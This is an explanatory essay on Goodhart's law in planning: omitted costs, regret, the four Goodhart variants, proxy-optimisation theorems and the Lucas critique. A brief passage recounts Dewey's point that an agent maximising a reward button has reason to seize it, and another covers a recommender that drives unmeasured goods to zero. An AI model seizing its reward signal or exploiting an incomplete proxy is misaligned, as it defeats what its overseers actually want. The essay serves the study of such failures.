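# Goodhart's law in model-based planning: when a simulator's costs stand in for the true costs

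## Planning by a simulator's costs, and four ways it misleads

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people start to steer by it. The British economist Charles Goodhart put it forward in 1975 as a remark about monetary policy, and later writers have applied it to university audits, bank regulation and machine learning. It also bears on an everyday kind of planning, in which someone who cannot try plans out in the world tries them in a model and carries out the one with the lowest cost there. The planner is then using the model's cost as the measure to steer by.

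### Why planners use a model, and what is in it

Planners rely on a simulator's costs because real trials are expensive or impossible. A city can build a ring road only once. A factory could test a new schedule every week, but there are far too many possible schedules to test them all, and a bad one loses customers during the test.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes the difficulty in general terms. In the textbook picture, an agent has a function that scores every action, and it chooses the action with the highest score (arg max). A video game player who can hold the whole game in mind comes close to this picture. An agent that is part of the world it acts on has no such function to consult. It takes one action and never sees how the others would have scored. It is also smaller than the world, so it cannot store an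 accurate and detailed copy of it. A planner's model stands in for the missing function and has to be simpler than that function.

A plan x is whatever the planner chooses, such as a design, a schedule, a policy or a sequence of actions. Its true cost, C(x), is everything the planner's principal (the client, employer or public the planner works for) would count against the plan after living with it. Its model cost is the cost the model predicts before the plan is carried out. The model cost is a proxy, a quantity the planner can obtain and uses in place of one they can't.

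That figure comes from two parts of the model, a simulator that predicts what will happen if the plan goes ahead and a cost function that puts a number on the prediction. Either can be wrong while the other is right. A simulator of the ring road may underestimate how many drivers will switch to it, even though the cost function values each minute of delay correctly. Or the simulator may predict both traffic and noise well, but the cost function may count only the minutes of delay and ignore the noise.

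These two errors require different checks. Anyone can test the simulator's predictions by counting the cars. But if the cost function gives noise a weight of zero, a count won't reveal it, because the predictions were all correct. Someone has to ask the people who live beside the road to find that error.

Demski and Garrabrant make a similar distinction for artificial agents and credit it to Daniel Dewey. An agent that tries to get a high output from a reward button has a reason to seize the button. That reason disappears if the agent instead predicts each plan's outcome and scores it with the rule it already has, because that rule gives no special credit for seizing the button. This design addresses that one failure, but writing a scoring rule that captures what people want is still as hard as before.

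### A warehouse that orders too much

Take a warehouse that sends out five pallets of fruit a week and has to decide how many pallets, x, to order at a time. Each order costs 20 in fees and handling. There are 5/x orders a week, so ordering costs 100/x a week. Stock falls from x to nothing between deliveries, which leaves x/2 pallets in the building on average, and at 2 per pallet per week storage costs x. The simulator here is the part that predicts the number of orders and the average stock. The cost function is the pair of prices, 20 and 2. Together they give:

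model cost = 100/x + x

Larger orders save on fees but add to storage costs. *How Many Parts to Make at Once* (1913), an article in the magazine *Factory*, described the same trade-off in manufacturing, where set-up costs limit how small a batch is worth making and interest on tied-up capital limits how large. In the warehouse, the sum of the two terms is lowest where they are equal, at x = 10, so the planner orders ten pallets every two weeks and budgets 20 a week.

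But fruit spoils, and the model has no term for spoilage. Bigger orders sit longer, so spoilage adds 3x a week to the cost. The true cost is therefore C(x) = 100/x + 4x, which is 50 at ten pallets. The best order size is five pallets, at a true cost of 40.

| Pallets per order | Model cost | Spoilage (omitted) | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 3 | 104 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
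| 20 | 25 | 60 | 85 |
| 50 | 52 | 150 | 202 |

The model correctly rules out orders of one pallet and of fifty. Its errors are among the plans it scores well. It ranks ten pallets above five and gives five and twenty the same score, although the true cost of twenty is more than twice that of five.

The fault could lie in either the simulator or the cost function. If the simulator tracks how many pallets are in the building but not their condition, it never predicts rotten fruit. If it does track their condition but the cost function assigns no cost to a rotten pallet, the predicted rot doesn't affect the calculated cost. Both faults produce the same figures in the table, but they need different repairs.

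### Disappointment and regret

Two quantities measure how badly the warehouse did. Disappointment, which measures the error in the forecast, is the realised cost of the chosen plan minus its model cost, or 50 − 20 = 30. Regret, which measures the error in the choice, is the realised cost of the chosen plan minus the true cost of the best available plan, or 50 − 40 = 10.

Disappointment can occur without regret. Suppose that fruit never spoils, and that the model leaves out a pest inspection that costs 30 a week whatever the order size. The planner again picks ten pallets, at a predicted cost of 20 and a true cost of 50. Disappointment is 30, as before. Regret is zero, because the inspection adds 30 to the cost of every order size and ten pallets is still the cheapest.

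In the opposite case, which is easier to miss, the model forecasts the cost of its plan correctly but a cheaper plan exists. In the example of the fruit that spoils, the planner might respond to a bad year by adding a flat spoilage allowance of 30 a week to the model, the recorded loss for orders of ten pallets. The model cost is now 100/x + x + 30, which is still lowest at ten pallets. The model cost and the realised cost are both 50 there, but the warehouse still pays 10 a week more than it needs to because the model doesn't account for smaller orders spoiling less.

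Anyone judging a plan should know whether the figure in question is disappointment or regret. Disappointment measures a real problem for a finance officer who set aside 20 and received a bill for 50, and it can be calculated from the forecast and the bill. For someone choosing between plans, regret is what counts, but it is much harder to observe because it depends on the true cost of a plan that nobody carried out. Estimating that cost takes a trial of the alternative or a better model. An auditor who only compares forecasts with bills will fault the planner who forgot the inspection fee but chose the best order size, and pass the planner who used a flat spoilage allowance and chose a worse one.

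An omitted cost therefore affects the choice only if it differs between the available plans. The inspection fee is the same for every order size, so leaving it out is harmless when the firm is choosing only an order size. But closing the warehouse would avoid the fee. Suppose another depot could supply the same customers for 45 a week. The model puts the warehouse's cost at 20, so the firm keeps it open. The realised cost is 50, which gives a regret of 5.

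### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to hold down inflation by managing a monetary aggregate, a particular measure of the money in an economy. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relation to nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. He writes that the oil shock and a property boom and bust might have weakened them anyway, but the breakdowns looked most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had targeted.

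Goodhart's own case was British monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the original paper, begins with the new approach that the UK authorities adopted in 1971, and he calls the experience of running it troublesome. He gave the paper in Sydney in July 1975, at a conference whose proceedings the Reserve Bank of Australia published the next year. The bank identifies the paper in its bibliography as the first reference to the law. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He has since described this as a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

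The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from a 1997 article on university audits by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following an essay by Keith Hoskin (McIntyre, 2000). Goodhart wrote of a tendency in observed regularities, whereas Strathern's more general wording implies that the loss is certain and complete. It need not be, since the model cost in the warehouse example still separates very bad order sizes from passable ones.

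Goodhart's wording is the more useful one for a planner. The regularity is the match between model cost and true cost on the plans that people have tried so far, and the pressure is the search for the lowest model cost. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that optimising a proxy implicitly seeks out the places where the proxy overstates the true value. For costs, this means that a search for low-cost plans is also a search for plans whose true cost the model underestimates. This happens whether or not anyone intends it, because the planner ranks plans by a figure that contains errors.

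### The four variants

Neither wording gives a mechanism. Scott Garrabrant first listed four. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how David Manheim then helped him turn the list into a paper.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a decision-maker, the regulator, who faces a set of possible states. A goal G and a metric M each assign a number to every state. The regulator cares about G but can act only on M, most simply by permitting only the states where M is at least some threshold c. They call raising c selection pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relation between G and M collapse.

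In their setting higher values are better, so a planner working with costs has to reverse the signs. G is minus the true cost, M is minus the model cost, and raising the threshold means lowering the highest model cost that the planner will accept. In the warehouse, a ceiling of 25 permits every order size from five pallets to twenty, while a ceiling of 20 permits only an order of ten pallets. The lower ceiling excludes the order of twenty, which has a true cost of 85, but it also excludes the best plan.

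A company that plans wind farms could meet all four variants in a single project.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because model costs are estimates with errors, and choosing the lowest one also selects for errors that make it too low. If the company surveys a hundred sites for a week each and picks the one with the cheapest forecast power, that site is probably windy, but its survey week was probably also windier than usual. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

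In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches plans unlike the ones the model was accurate on. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. If a company learned the relation near the ground and lets its software choose any height, it may get a design for a height where the relation no longer holds.

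Causal Goodhart arises when carrying out the plan changes the relation between model cost and true cost. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, windmills affect the wind, so building enough of them in one area can invalidate the wind-speed model used to choose the site. This can happen even if the survey was accurate, because it described the area before the windmills were built.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents with their own goals influence the measure or the planner's choice. For example, landowners who learn how the company ranks its sites might invite the surveyors in the windiest month.

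Manheim and Garrabrant define the forms separately because they find it useful, but they state that the forms "often occur together". In the wind farm example, the landowners' trick adds to the survey error, so the company sees a larger regressional effect with an adversarial cause. According to the paper, this is typical, since other agents do their damage through the earlier mechanisms.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be much use and that regressional error does not seem to be what the law was originally about. Manheim and Garrabrant concede part of this in a footnote, saying that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others first discussed. But the history gives them some support on regressional error. The central banks picked whichever aggregate had been steadiest until then,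 and that steadiness was probably partly luck. Some of the later breakdown may therefore have been regressional, though Goodhart does not divide it up this way.

The four variants differ in how much harm they do. Arbital's entry gives a case, which it credits to Garrabrant, where the proxy and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated. The option with the highest proxy value will then fall short of its score, but picking it is still the best strategy given the available information. The entry adds that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which optimising a proxy does harm. Researchers have since proposed formal ways to separate the helpful cases from the harmful ones, and *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, extends this work to questions of causality.

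Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the variants appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. They offer this as a rule of thumb and report no test of it. The order is plausible for the case they have in mind, a search powerful enough to create its own adversaries, but it is a poor guide when adversaries already exist. The landowners, for example, can mislead a company that compares only three sites. In either case, as Demski and Garrabrant warn, a planner who has dealt with some of the variants should not assume that the others have gone away.

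## Finding the costs the model leaves out

No model contains every cost, so a planner has to work out which omissions will lead to a worse choice of plan. A cost that is the same for every plan, like the warehouse's inspection fee, can be ignored however large it is. The harm from omitting any other cost depends on how steeply that cost changes from one plan to the next, and for small omissions a short formula gives the size of the harm.

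### The cost of a small omission

Write m(x) for the model cost and g(x) for the omitted term, so that the true cost is C(x) = m(x) + g(x). The planner picks the x where m is lowest. At that point the model cost is level, and a small step in either direction barely changes it. The omitted term usually still has a slope there, g'(x), so a small step in the right direction lowers g and costs almost nothing in m. Further steps cost more, because the model cost rises faster and faster as the plan moves away from its optimum. The second derivative m''(x), which measures how sharply the curve bends, sets that rate. The two effects balance at a distance of about g'(x)/m''(x) from the planner's choice, and the saving that the planner missed is

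regret ≈ g'(x)² / (2 × m''(x))

where both derivatives are those at the model's optimum.

In the warehouse the model cost was 100/x + x, which is lowest at ten pallets, where its second derivative, 200/x³, is 0.2. Suppose the fruit keeps well and spoilage costs only 0.1x a week. The omitted term has a slope of 0.1, so the formula gives a regret of 0.01/0.4, or 0.025 a week. Ten pallets really cost 21 a week and the best order, about nine and a half pallets, costs 20.976, so the exact regret is 0.024. The model predicted a cost of 20, so the disappointment is 1, about forty times the regret. A finance officer would notice that error, but adding spoilage to the model would hardly improve the order size.

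Because the formula squares the slope, halving an omitted term cuts the regret to a quarter. A model can therefore leave out many small costs and still lead to good plans. The formula also divides by the bend of the model cost, so the same omission does more harm where that curve is nearly flat. There the model barely distinguishes between neighbouring plans, and the omitted term has more say in which of them is best. (The same flatness lets a planner choose among near-optimal alternatives on other grounds, which a later section takes up.)

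The formula fails for the original spoilage cost of 3x a week. It predicts a regret of 22.5 when the true figure is 10, and it puts the best order at an impossible minus five pallets. It assumes that the second derivative of the model cost is the same everywhere as at ten pallets. At five pallets the second derivative is 1.6, eight times as large, so the model cost rises much faster as orders shrink than the formula assumes. The formula can also underestimate regret. If the model had left out a saving of 0.5x from ordering in bulk, the best order would have been larger than ten, where the second derivative is smaller, and the formula would have given a regret of 0.63 when the true figure was 0.86.

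The formula also does not apply to a choice between a few separate plans, where a small omission usually has no effect. Suppose two suppliers quote 100 and 104. If the cheaper one's late deliveries cost an extra 3, it is still the better choice and the regret is zero. If they cost an extra 10, the regret is 6. An omission causes regret only when the difference in omitted costs exceeds the gap between the quotes, so it is less likely to matter when the gap between the top two plans is wide.

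Whether an omission is harmless also depends on what the planner can vary. The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates this with an old story about Soviet nail factories, which officials judged by the number of nails and which made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If a manager uses the count only to decide how many machines to run, it works well, because extra machines affect the value of the output only by making more nails. A smaller mould, however, raises the count and also shrinks each nail. The essay's general condition is that the decision should affect the outcome only through the measure. A planner who gains something new to vary, such as the mould after years of choosing only the number of machines, has to check the omitted terms again.

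### Omissions under a shared budget

In the warehouse, the omitted cost rose directly with the order. Often the link is indirect, because the plan takes money, time or space from things the model leaves out and spends it on things the model includes. A discussion below *Constructing Goodhart* gives a simple example. A plan is a pair of numbers, x and y, and its true value is x + y, where higher is better. The budget allows any pair within the circle x² + y² ≤ 1. Because y is hard to measure, the planner maximises only x.

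The best plan has x and y both at 0.71, for a total of 1.41. The plan with the highest x is x = 1, y = 0, for a total of 1, which gives a regret of 0.41.

The proxy is a good guide for part of the search. Near the centre of the disc, the planner can raise x without changing y, so each increase in x also increases the true value. At the edge, more x means less y. As a search for more x moves round the edge from the point x = 0, y = 1, the true value climbs from 1 to 1.41 and then falls back to 1, while x keeps rising. One participant in the discussion observes that the interior of the disc is needed to explain why anyone would trust x in the first place.

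The essay also explains why organisations tend to start at the edge. When a change improves one thing and harms nothing, everyone agrees to it and it soon happens. Eventually only trade-offs remain, which economists call Pareto optimality, and any further gain in the counted quantity makes something else worse. The first step can still be worthwhile, since a factory that makes a few needlessly perfect nails would do well to make more nails. But the harm comes sooner than it would from a random starting point.

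The figure of 0.41 depends on x and y being equally valuable. If the true value is x + wy, the best plan is worth √(1 + w²), and the plan with the highest x is still worth 1. The regret is 0.005 when w is 0.1 and 2.16 when w is 3. For small w, it is close to w²/2, so it again grows with the square of the omission. The result also depends on the shared limit. If x and y had separate limits, the planner could push x to its maximum and leave y where it was.

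Now take a household that divides a fixed budget between several goods. Let fᵢ be the share it spends on good i and wᵢ the weight of that good, with the weights adding up to one. Suppose the value of a plan is the sum of wᵢ log fᵢ, so that each doubling of the spending on a good adds the same amount. The best plan spends in proportion to the weights. A planner who believes that the weights are vᵢ will spend in proportion to those, and the household loses

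Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/vᵢ)

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the assumed weights, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the planner assumes 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.51 in natural logarithms. The household would lose the same amount if it had 40 per cent less to spend but spent it perfectly.

Small errors in the weights cause only small losses here too. The household's loss is 0.02 with assumed weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.005 with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If the planner leaves out a good, its assumed weight is zero, so the plan spends nothing on it and the loss is infinite.

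That infinity comes from the logarithm, which treats having none of a good as infinitely bad. This is reasonable for water but much less so for books. Suppose instead that the value of each good grows with the square root of the spending on it, and that the two goods matter equally. Forgetting one of them then gives a total value of 1, when 1.41 was possible. These figures match the disc's because the two problems are the same. If x and y are the square roots of the two budget shares, then shares that add up to one give the circle x² + y² = 1. By forgetting one good, the household therefore loses 29 per cent of the attainable value with square roots, whereas its loss with the logarithm is infinite. To tell which case applies, the planner has to ask what happens to the principal as the forgotten good runs out.

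### How bad it can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world as a list of attributes and assume the principal wants more of each. A constraint stops all the attributes from rising together, and each has a minimum value. A machine then maximises a proxy that counts only some of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a counted one, and get a better score, so the search could not have finished. They point out that this may do no harm, since the principal might care very little about the omitted attributes.

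The second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. The first is that, for any chosen level of true value, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or worse than the chosen level. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, maximising any incomplete proxy leaves the principal below the chosen level, however low that level is.

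Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical reply to the theorem, gives an example of how this happens. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ must not exceed 20. The best plan sets x and y both to 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. If y cannot go below zero, the machine sets x to 4.25 and y to zero, for a true value of 4.25. If y can fall to −10, the machine takes it there, because that lets x rise slightly, to 4.32. The true value is then −5.7. The machine has given up ten units of y for 0.07 units of x, and if y could fall further, it would give up a hundred more for an even smaller gain.

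Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong as an account of when proxies fail. It is too weak because it can hold while the proxy does some good. For example, if y cannot fall below zero, the total rises from 4 to 4.25 for a principal who starts from x = 2, y = 2, because the bound limits the damage. The condition is too strong because it rules out any true value that has a worst possible level, and proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

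Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if every truly best state has some omitted attribute above its minimum. The search drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, so it must then miss the best state, and regret is certain. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum in the current state and every feasible state that minimises that attribute is worse than the current one. Then the finished search leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. The example satisfies Actual Balance when it starts at x = 3, y = 3, which is worth 6, but not when it starts at x = 2, y = 2.

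Actual Balance is the easier condition for a planner to use, since it starts from what people already have. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department can probably accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no number of papers will make up for losing all significance.

These theorems establish which way a search moves the omitted attributes but not how fast, as Neth acknowledges, and a search that stops early may do no harm. The size of the eventual loss depends on the constraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theory with a system that recommends content, where the true value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four must not add up to more than 100, and the designers count only the first two. As the search proceeds,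 true value rises, levels off and then falls. The search ends with revenue and quality at 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1 where the best possible is 20. It doesn't push diversity or well-being below zero, because the square of a negative number is positive and would use up part of the 100. The loss can grow without limit only if lowering an omitted attribute always leaves a little more room for the counted ones, as it does under Neth's constraint.

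The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in 2020. The meta-review was positive overall but recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. In most engineering and public planning, the omitted quantities have lower limits, and people intervene before the search is over. The paper's first theorem is still useful there for predicting which quantities will suffer.

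### A bomber for every dollar

An early large-scale case comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation largely funded by the US Air Force. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, describes RAND's first big systems analysis, which compared ways to bomb the Soviet Union. A team under Edwin Paxson finished it soon after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The team calculated results for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs, assuming a single-strike campaign and looking for the most damage at the lowest dollar cost. The answer was a huge number of cheap, mass-produced bombers of Second World War type, armed with atomic bombs.

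The analysis counted dollars but not fissile material, which the United States had little of and which all the bombers had to share. Leaving out a limit like this can reverse a ranking. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a cheap bomber costs 1 and reaches its target half the time, an advanced one costs 4 and gets through nine times in ten, and each carries one bomb. A budget of 100 buys 100 cheap bombers, which hit 50 targets, or 25 advanced ones, which hit 22 or 23. But if there are only 25 bombs, the cheap fleet hits 12 or 13 targets and the advanced fleet still hits 22 or 23. The advanced fleet stays ahead until there are 45 bombs.

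Hounshell calls the study a debacle, but his account does not include a corrected calculation, so it gives no figure for regret. The Air Force's reaction is weak evidence about the missing stockpile. Its officers, nearly all pilots, hated the study, but they wanted a bomber that would push the limits of performance and would have disliked a fleet of cheap ones anyway. RAND's response is better evidence. Its researchers thoroughly reviewed their methods and wrote at length about what they called the specification problem, which included exactly what an analysis should optimise. Their next large study, on air defence, also failed to produce a workable general approach. RAND then gave up on a complete theory of air warfare and turned to narrower questions, such as where to base bombers, with much more success.

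When the question is narrower, fewer of the omitted terms differ between the plans. The number of bombs can determine which fleet is best, but it is much the same whichever base a fixed fleet uses, so leaving it out of a comparison of bases does less harm.

### Leaving costs out on purpose

Planners leave out some costs by oversight, but they leave out many knowingly, because measuring everything would be too expensive. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommendation system with four attributes, advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are expensive to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. They compare the problem to the economics of contracts, where the parties leave gaps by mistake, because a court could not enforce a clause, or because anticipating every case and drafting for it takes too much effort.

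Neth's rule is that a planner should pay to find and use the true measure if doing so costs less than the regret, which Neth calls the ideal proxy loss. In the warehouse, spoilage of 0.1x a week causes a regret of about 1.2 a year, so even a cheap study of it would be a waste. Spoilage of 3x causes a regret of 520 a year, so a study that cost 100 would pay for itself in under three months. The rule is awkward to apply because the planner needs to know the loss to decide whether to measure it, but a rough guess at how steeply the omitted cost varies between plans is often enough. The regret formula is badly wrong for the larger spoilage cost, but it still leads to the right decision about the study.

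A more detailed model also has more quantities to estimate, and each estimate brings errors of its own. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a collection based on RAND's courses for officers and officials, has a chapter on pitfalls that includes a section headed "Analysis Is Necessarily Incomplete" and also lists excessive attention to detail among the common fallacies.

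A planner can easily list what the model omits. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, an earlier RAND text, work through a long example of military planning and then close with a chapter of criticism. Its first part, "Analysis Omits", covers matters such as mixed forces, unconventional tactics and the timing of purchases. In their introduction, they explain the purpose of this openness by distinguishing an intuitive judgment, which is only as good as the person who makes it, from a considered opinion, whose reasoning others can see. An audience that can see the reasoning has some chance of reaching its own opinion, and a list of omissions gives it a place to start.

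A planner who knowingly drops a term usually hopes that it will behave like noise and average out. Manheim and Garrabrant call an omitted influence on the goal an ignored additional cause, and they classify the resulting failure by whether that hope is justified. If the omitted influence varies in the same way as the error the planner already allowed for, the result is a worse case of regressional Goodhart. If it is distributed differently, or affects the goal nonlinearly, the failure is extremal.

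An omitted cost can look like noise in the records. Suppose the warehouse had always ordered two pallets at a time. The model would have predicted 52 a week, the bills would have come to 58, and a planner could easily have put the difference of 6 down to ordinary variation. At ten pallets, the model predicts 20 and the bill is 50. Spoilage depends on the order size, so it isn't noise, but orders of a single size could not reveal that. A planner can correct for noise by marking up the forecast of the winning plan, as a later section explains, but an omitted cost that grows with the plan has to be added to the model.

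### Checking a cost function for what is missing

A planner cannot look for unknown costs directly, but can inspect the things that a missing cost would distort. This is best done before the search for a plan, because people have a reason to defend the winning plan once they have one.

The natural place to begin is a list of what the plan will use and affect. The costing chapters in Quade and Boucher are a good example. One of them estimates the cost of an imaginary bomber, the B-x, starting with the number of people needed for operation, maintenance, administration and support. It then goes through three stages in the system's life: development, initial investment and yearly operation. The yearly costs include training replacement staff and replacing lost aircraft. Going through a plan's life in order helps because a simulator built for one stage tends to leave out the costs of the others.

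**What would the search push to its limit?** For each item on the list, the planner checks whether the model includes a price or a bound. If the model has neither, and cutting the item would free something the model does count, the first theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applies, and the search will cut the item as far as it can. Suppose the warehouse model also let the planner choose a storage temperature, with a charge for electricity but still no term for spoilage. The cheapest plan would switch the cooling off. Anyone who has worked in a warehouse could spot this problem without running the model.

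The same question about what the model left out is worth asking of a finished plan when a variable sits at the end of its range, though sometimes nothing important is missing. In another of Neth's examples, x and y together cannot exceed 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the planner counts only y. The search drives x to its minimum, which is the right choice because each unit of y is worth two of x.

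**What trade-offs do the prices imply?** Any cost function that adds up several terms sets a rate of exchange between them, and that rate is often absurd even when each price looks reasonable alone. In the warehouse model, an order costs 20 and storage costs 2 per pallet per week, so the model accepts ten extra pallet-weeks of storage to avoid one order. If the planner asks the warehouse manager whether saving one delivery is worth keeping ten more pallets of fruit for a week, the manager will point out that the fruit rots. Spoilage costs 3x a week for an order of x pallets, and the average stock is half the order, so spoilage adds 6 per pallet-week. Storage therefore really costs 8 per pallet-week, and avoiding an order is worth only two and a half pallet-weeks of storage.

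This check matters most for rare and serious events, because their weights are hard to judge by eye. A firm might plan routes for its delivery vans with a cost function of 1 per minute of driving and 100 per crash. These weights imply that the firm would accept one more crash to save more than 100 minutes. A faster style of driving that saved one minute a trip and caused one extra crash in every 200 trips would therefore score better. The firm can compare this trade-off with those it already accepts elsewhere. If repairs after a crash cost 5,000 and the firm values a minute of a van's time at 0.50, the repairs alone are worth 10,000 minutes, so the crash weight is too small by a factor of 100 even before counting injuries.

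People may refuse to answer such a question, or give an answer that changes with the wording, but the planner does not need a precise rate. In the example, any answer above 200 minutes rules out the faster driving, and the firm's own repair bills imply a figure far above that. It helps to ask about large amounts as well as small ones, because a fixed rate applies equally to the first pallet and the hundredth, which people rarely accept.

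Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more exact version of the check for quantities that share a budget. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the change in true value per unit of the shared resource it uses. At the best plan all the sensitivities are equal, because otherwise moving some of the resource from one attribute to another would raise the true value. The plan x = 1, y = 0 on the disc fails this test badly, since giving up 0.05 of x makes room for 0.31 of y. A planner who can't measure y can still ask whether a slight cut in x would make room for a lot more y.

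Sensitivity also helps to decide which terms to include when a model has room for only a few. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that counting the attributes that are most sensitive at the current state guarantees that small steps will raise the true value as well as the proxy. The proof assumes that the search reduces an omitted attribute only when this lets a counted one rise. Someone must also know the sensitivities, and Neth objects that a planner who could measure those would hardly need a proxy. That objection is fair if the sensitivities must be calculated exactly, but a rough ordering takes much less information, and the people who live with the current plan can often say what they are shortest of.

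If a plan already in use differs a lot from the model's choice, the planner can work out what prices would make the existing plan the best one. Suppose the warehouse has ordered five pallets at a time for years, but the model's best order is ten. With a storage price of p per pallet per week, the model's best order is the square root of 200/p. This gives ten pallets at the model's price of 2, and five at a price of 8. So the manager has been acting as if storage cost 6 more per pallet per week than it does in the model.

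The gap gives the planner a definite amount to ask the manager about, and the manager can probably explain it in a sentence. The model may still be right, since the order size might be a habit from a time when deliveries were cheaper. If a cost is missing, it could be spoilage, insurance or a shortage of floor space, and the gap alone doesn't show which. If the explanation is a real cost that nobody knows how to price, the planner can still hold the quantity at its present level and search only among plans that leave it there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, when the omitted attributes are held fixed, a gain on a proxy that values the counted attributes correctly is a gain in true value. They add that keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant is difficult, which is a reason to find out first what is in the set.

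## Working out what the plan itself will change

A model that includes every cost that matters and fits all the records can still fail if the plan itself changes the conditions that produced those records. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this failure, called causal Goodhart, differs from the regressional and extremal variants because it can happen without uncertainty and without any misunderstanding of how things are related.

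### Turbines that slow the wind

To put their windmill example into figures, suppose a company has measured the wind at a site perfectly, and each turbine it builds slows the wind across the whole site by 1 per cent of the original speed. (The figure is invented, and large enough to make the effect obvious.) If one turbine in undisturbed wind produces 1 unit of power, n turbines produce n × (1 − 0.01n)³ units, because the power in wind rises with the cube of its speed. A model that uses the surveyed wind speed predicts n units.

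| Turbines | Forecast output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 6.3 |

In the model, more turbines are always better, but actual output peaks at 25, and a site with 50 produces less than a site with ten. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one, and they distinguish intervening from selecting. A company that only compares sites doesn't change the wind, so it can suffer from survey error but not from this effect.

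### Where the plan breaks the link

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where an intervention can break the link between a measure and the goal.

A plan can change a cause that the simulator's costs and the true costs share. Suppose a bus company's records show that the routes with the fewest breakdowns also cost the least to run, because both figures depend on the age of the buses. The company's model uses breakdowns to forecast costs. If the company puts new buses on every route, breakdowns and costs both fall, so the plan works. But the breakdown figures are then useless for the next plan, because the remaining differences between routes are due to chance. If age contributes a standard deviation of 2 to each figure and independent chance contributes 1, the correlation between the figures is 0.8. Halving the spread in age lowers it to 0.5, and giving every route buses of the same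 age lowers it to zero. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which pupils' scores on two tests will probably be less closely correlated.

The plan can also act on an intermediary, something through which the goal affects the measure. Suppose a factory wants reliable machines and judges them by late deliveries. A breakdown stops production, the stock of finished goods runs out, and deliveries go out late. If the factory keeps its stock full by buying goods from another firm, late deliveries stop, but the machines break down as often as before. A model that forecasts repair bills from late deliveries will then wrongly predict lower bills. The factory could avoid this error by recording breakdowns directly.

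Finally, the plan can change the measure directly. Suppose a city's planning software scores road layouts by the average reading of the city's air monitors and also chooses where the monitors stand. It can lower the score by moving them from main roads to parks, without improving the air people breathe. The city should either keep the monitors in fixed positions or score layouts by the predicted air quality where people live.

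### Lucas on choosing policy by model

Sometimes the relation that changes is a habit people formed under the old policy. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this argument about the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. Those models had the general form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x is the policy, ε is a random shock and θ is a list of fixed numbers, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, put different policies into the model and compared the simulated results.

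Lucas objected that a new policy changes θ, because the numbers in θ summarise the decisions of households and firms. Those decisions depend on the income, prices and taxes that people expect, and their expectations depend on the policy in force. A simulation that keeps the old θ therefore describes people who still expect the old policy. Even a perfect estimate of the old θ is wrong for the new policy.

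One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his account, suppliers see the prices in their own market but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, suppliers partly mistake this for a rise in the relative price of their own goods, and produce more. To take invented figures, suppose output exceeds its normal level by half of any unexpected inflation (both in per cent), and people expect inflation of 2 per cent. The records will then fit the equation

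extra output = 0.5 × inflation − 1

The 1 in the equation is half of the inflation that people expected. A government that treats it as fixed will expect 6 per cent inflation to produce 2 per cent more output. But once people expect 6 per cent, the 1 becomes 3, and the government has higher inflation with no extra output, even though the equation fitted every year of the old policy.

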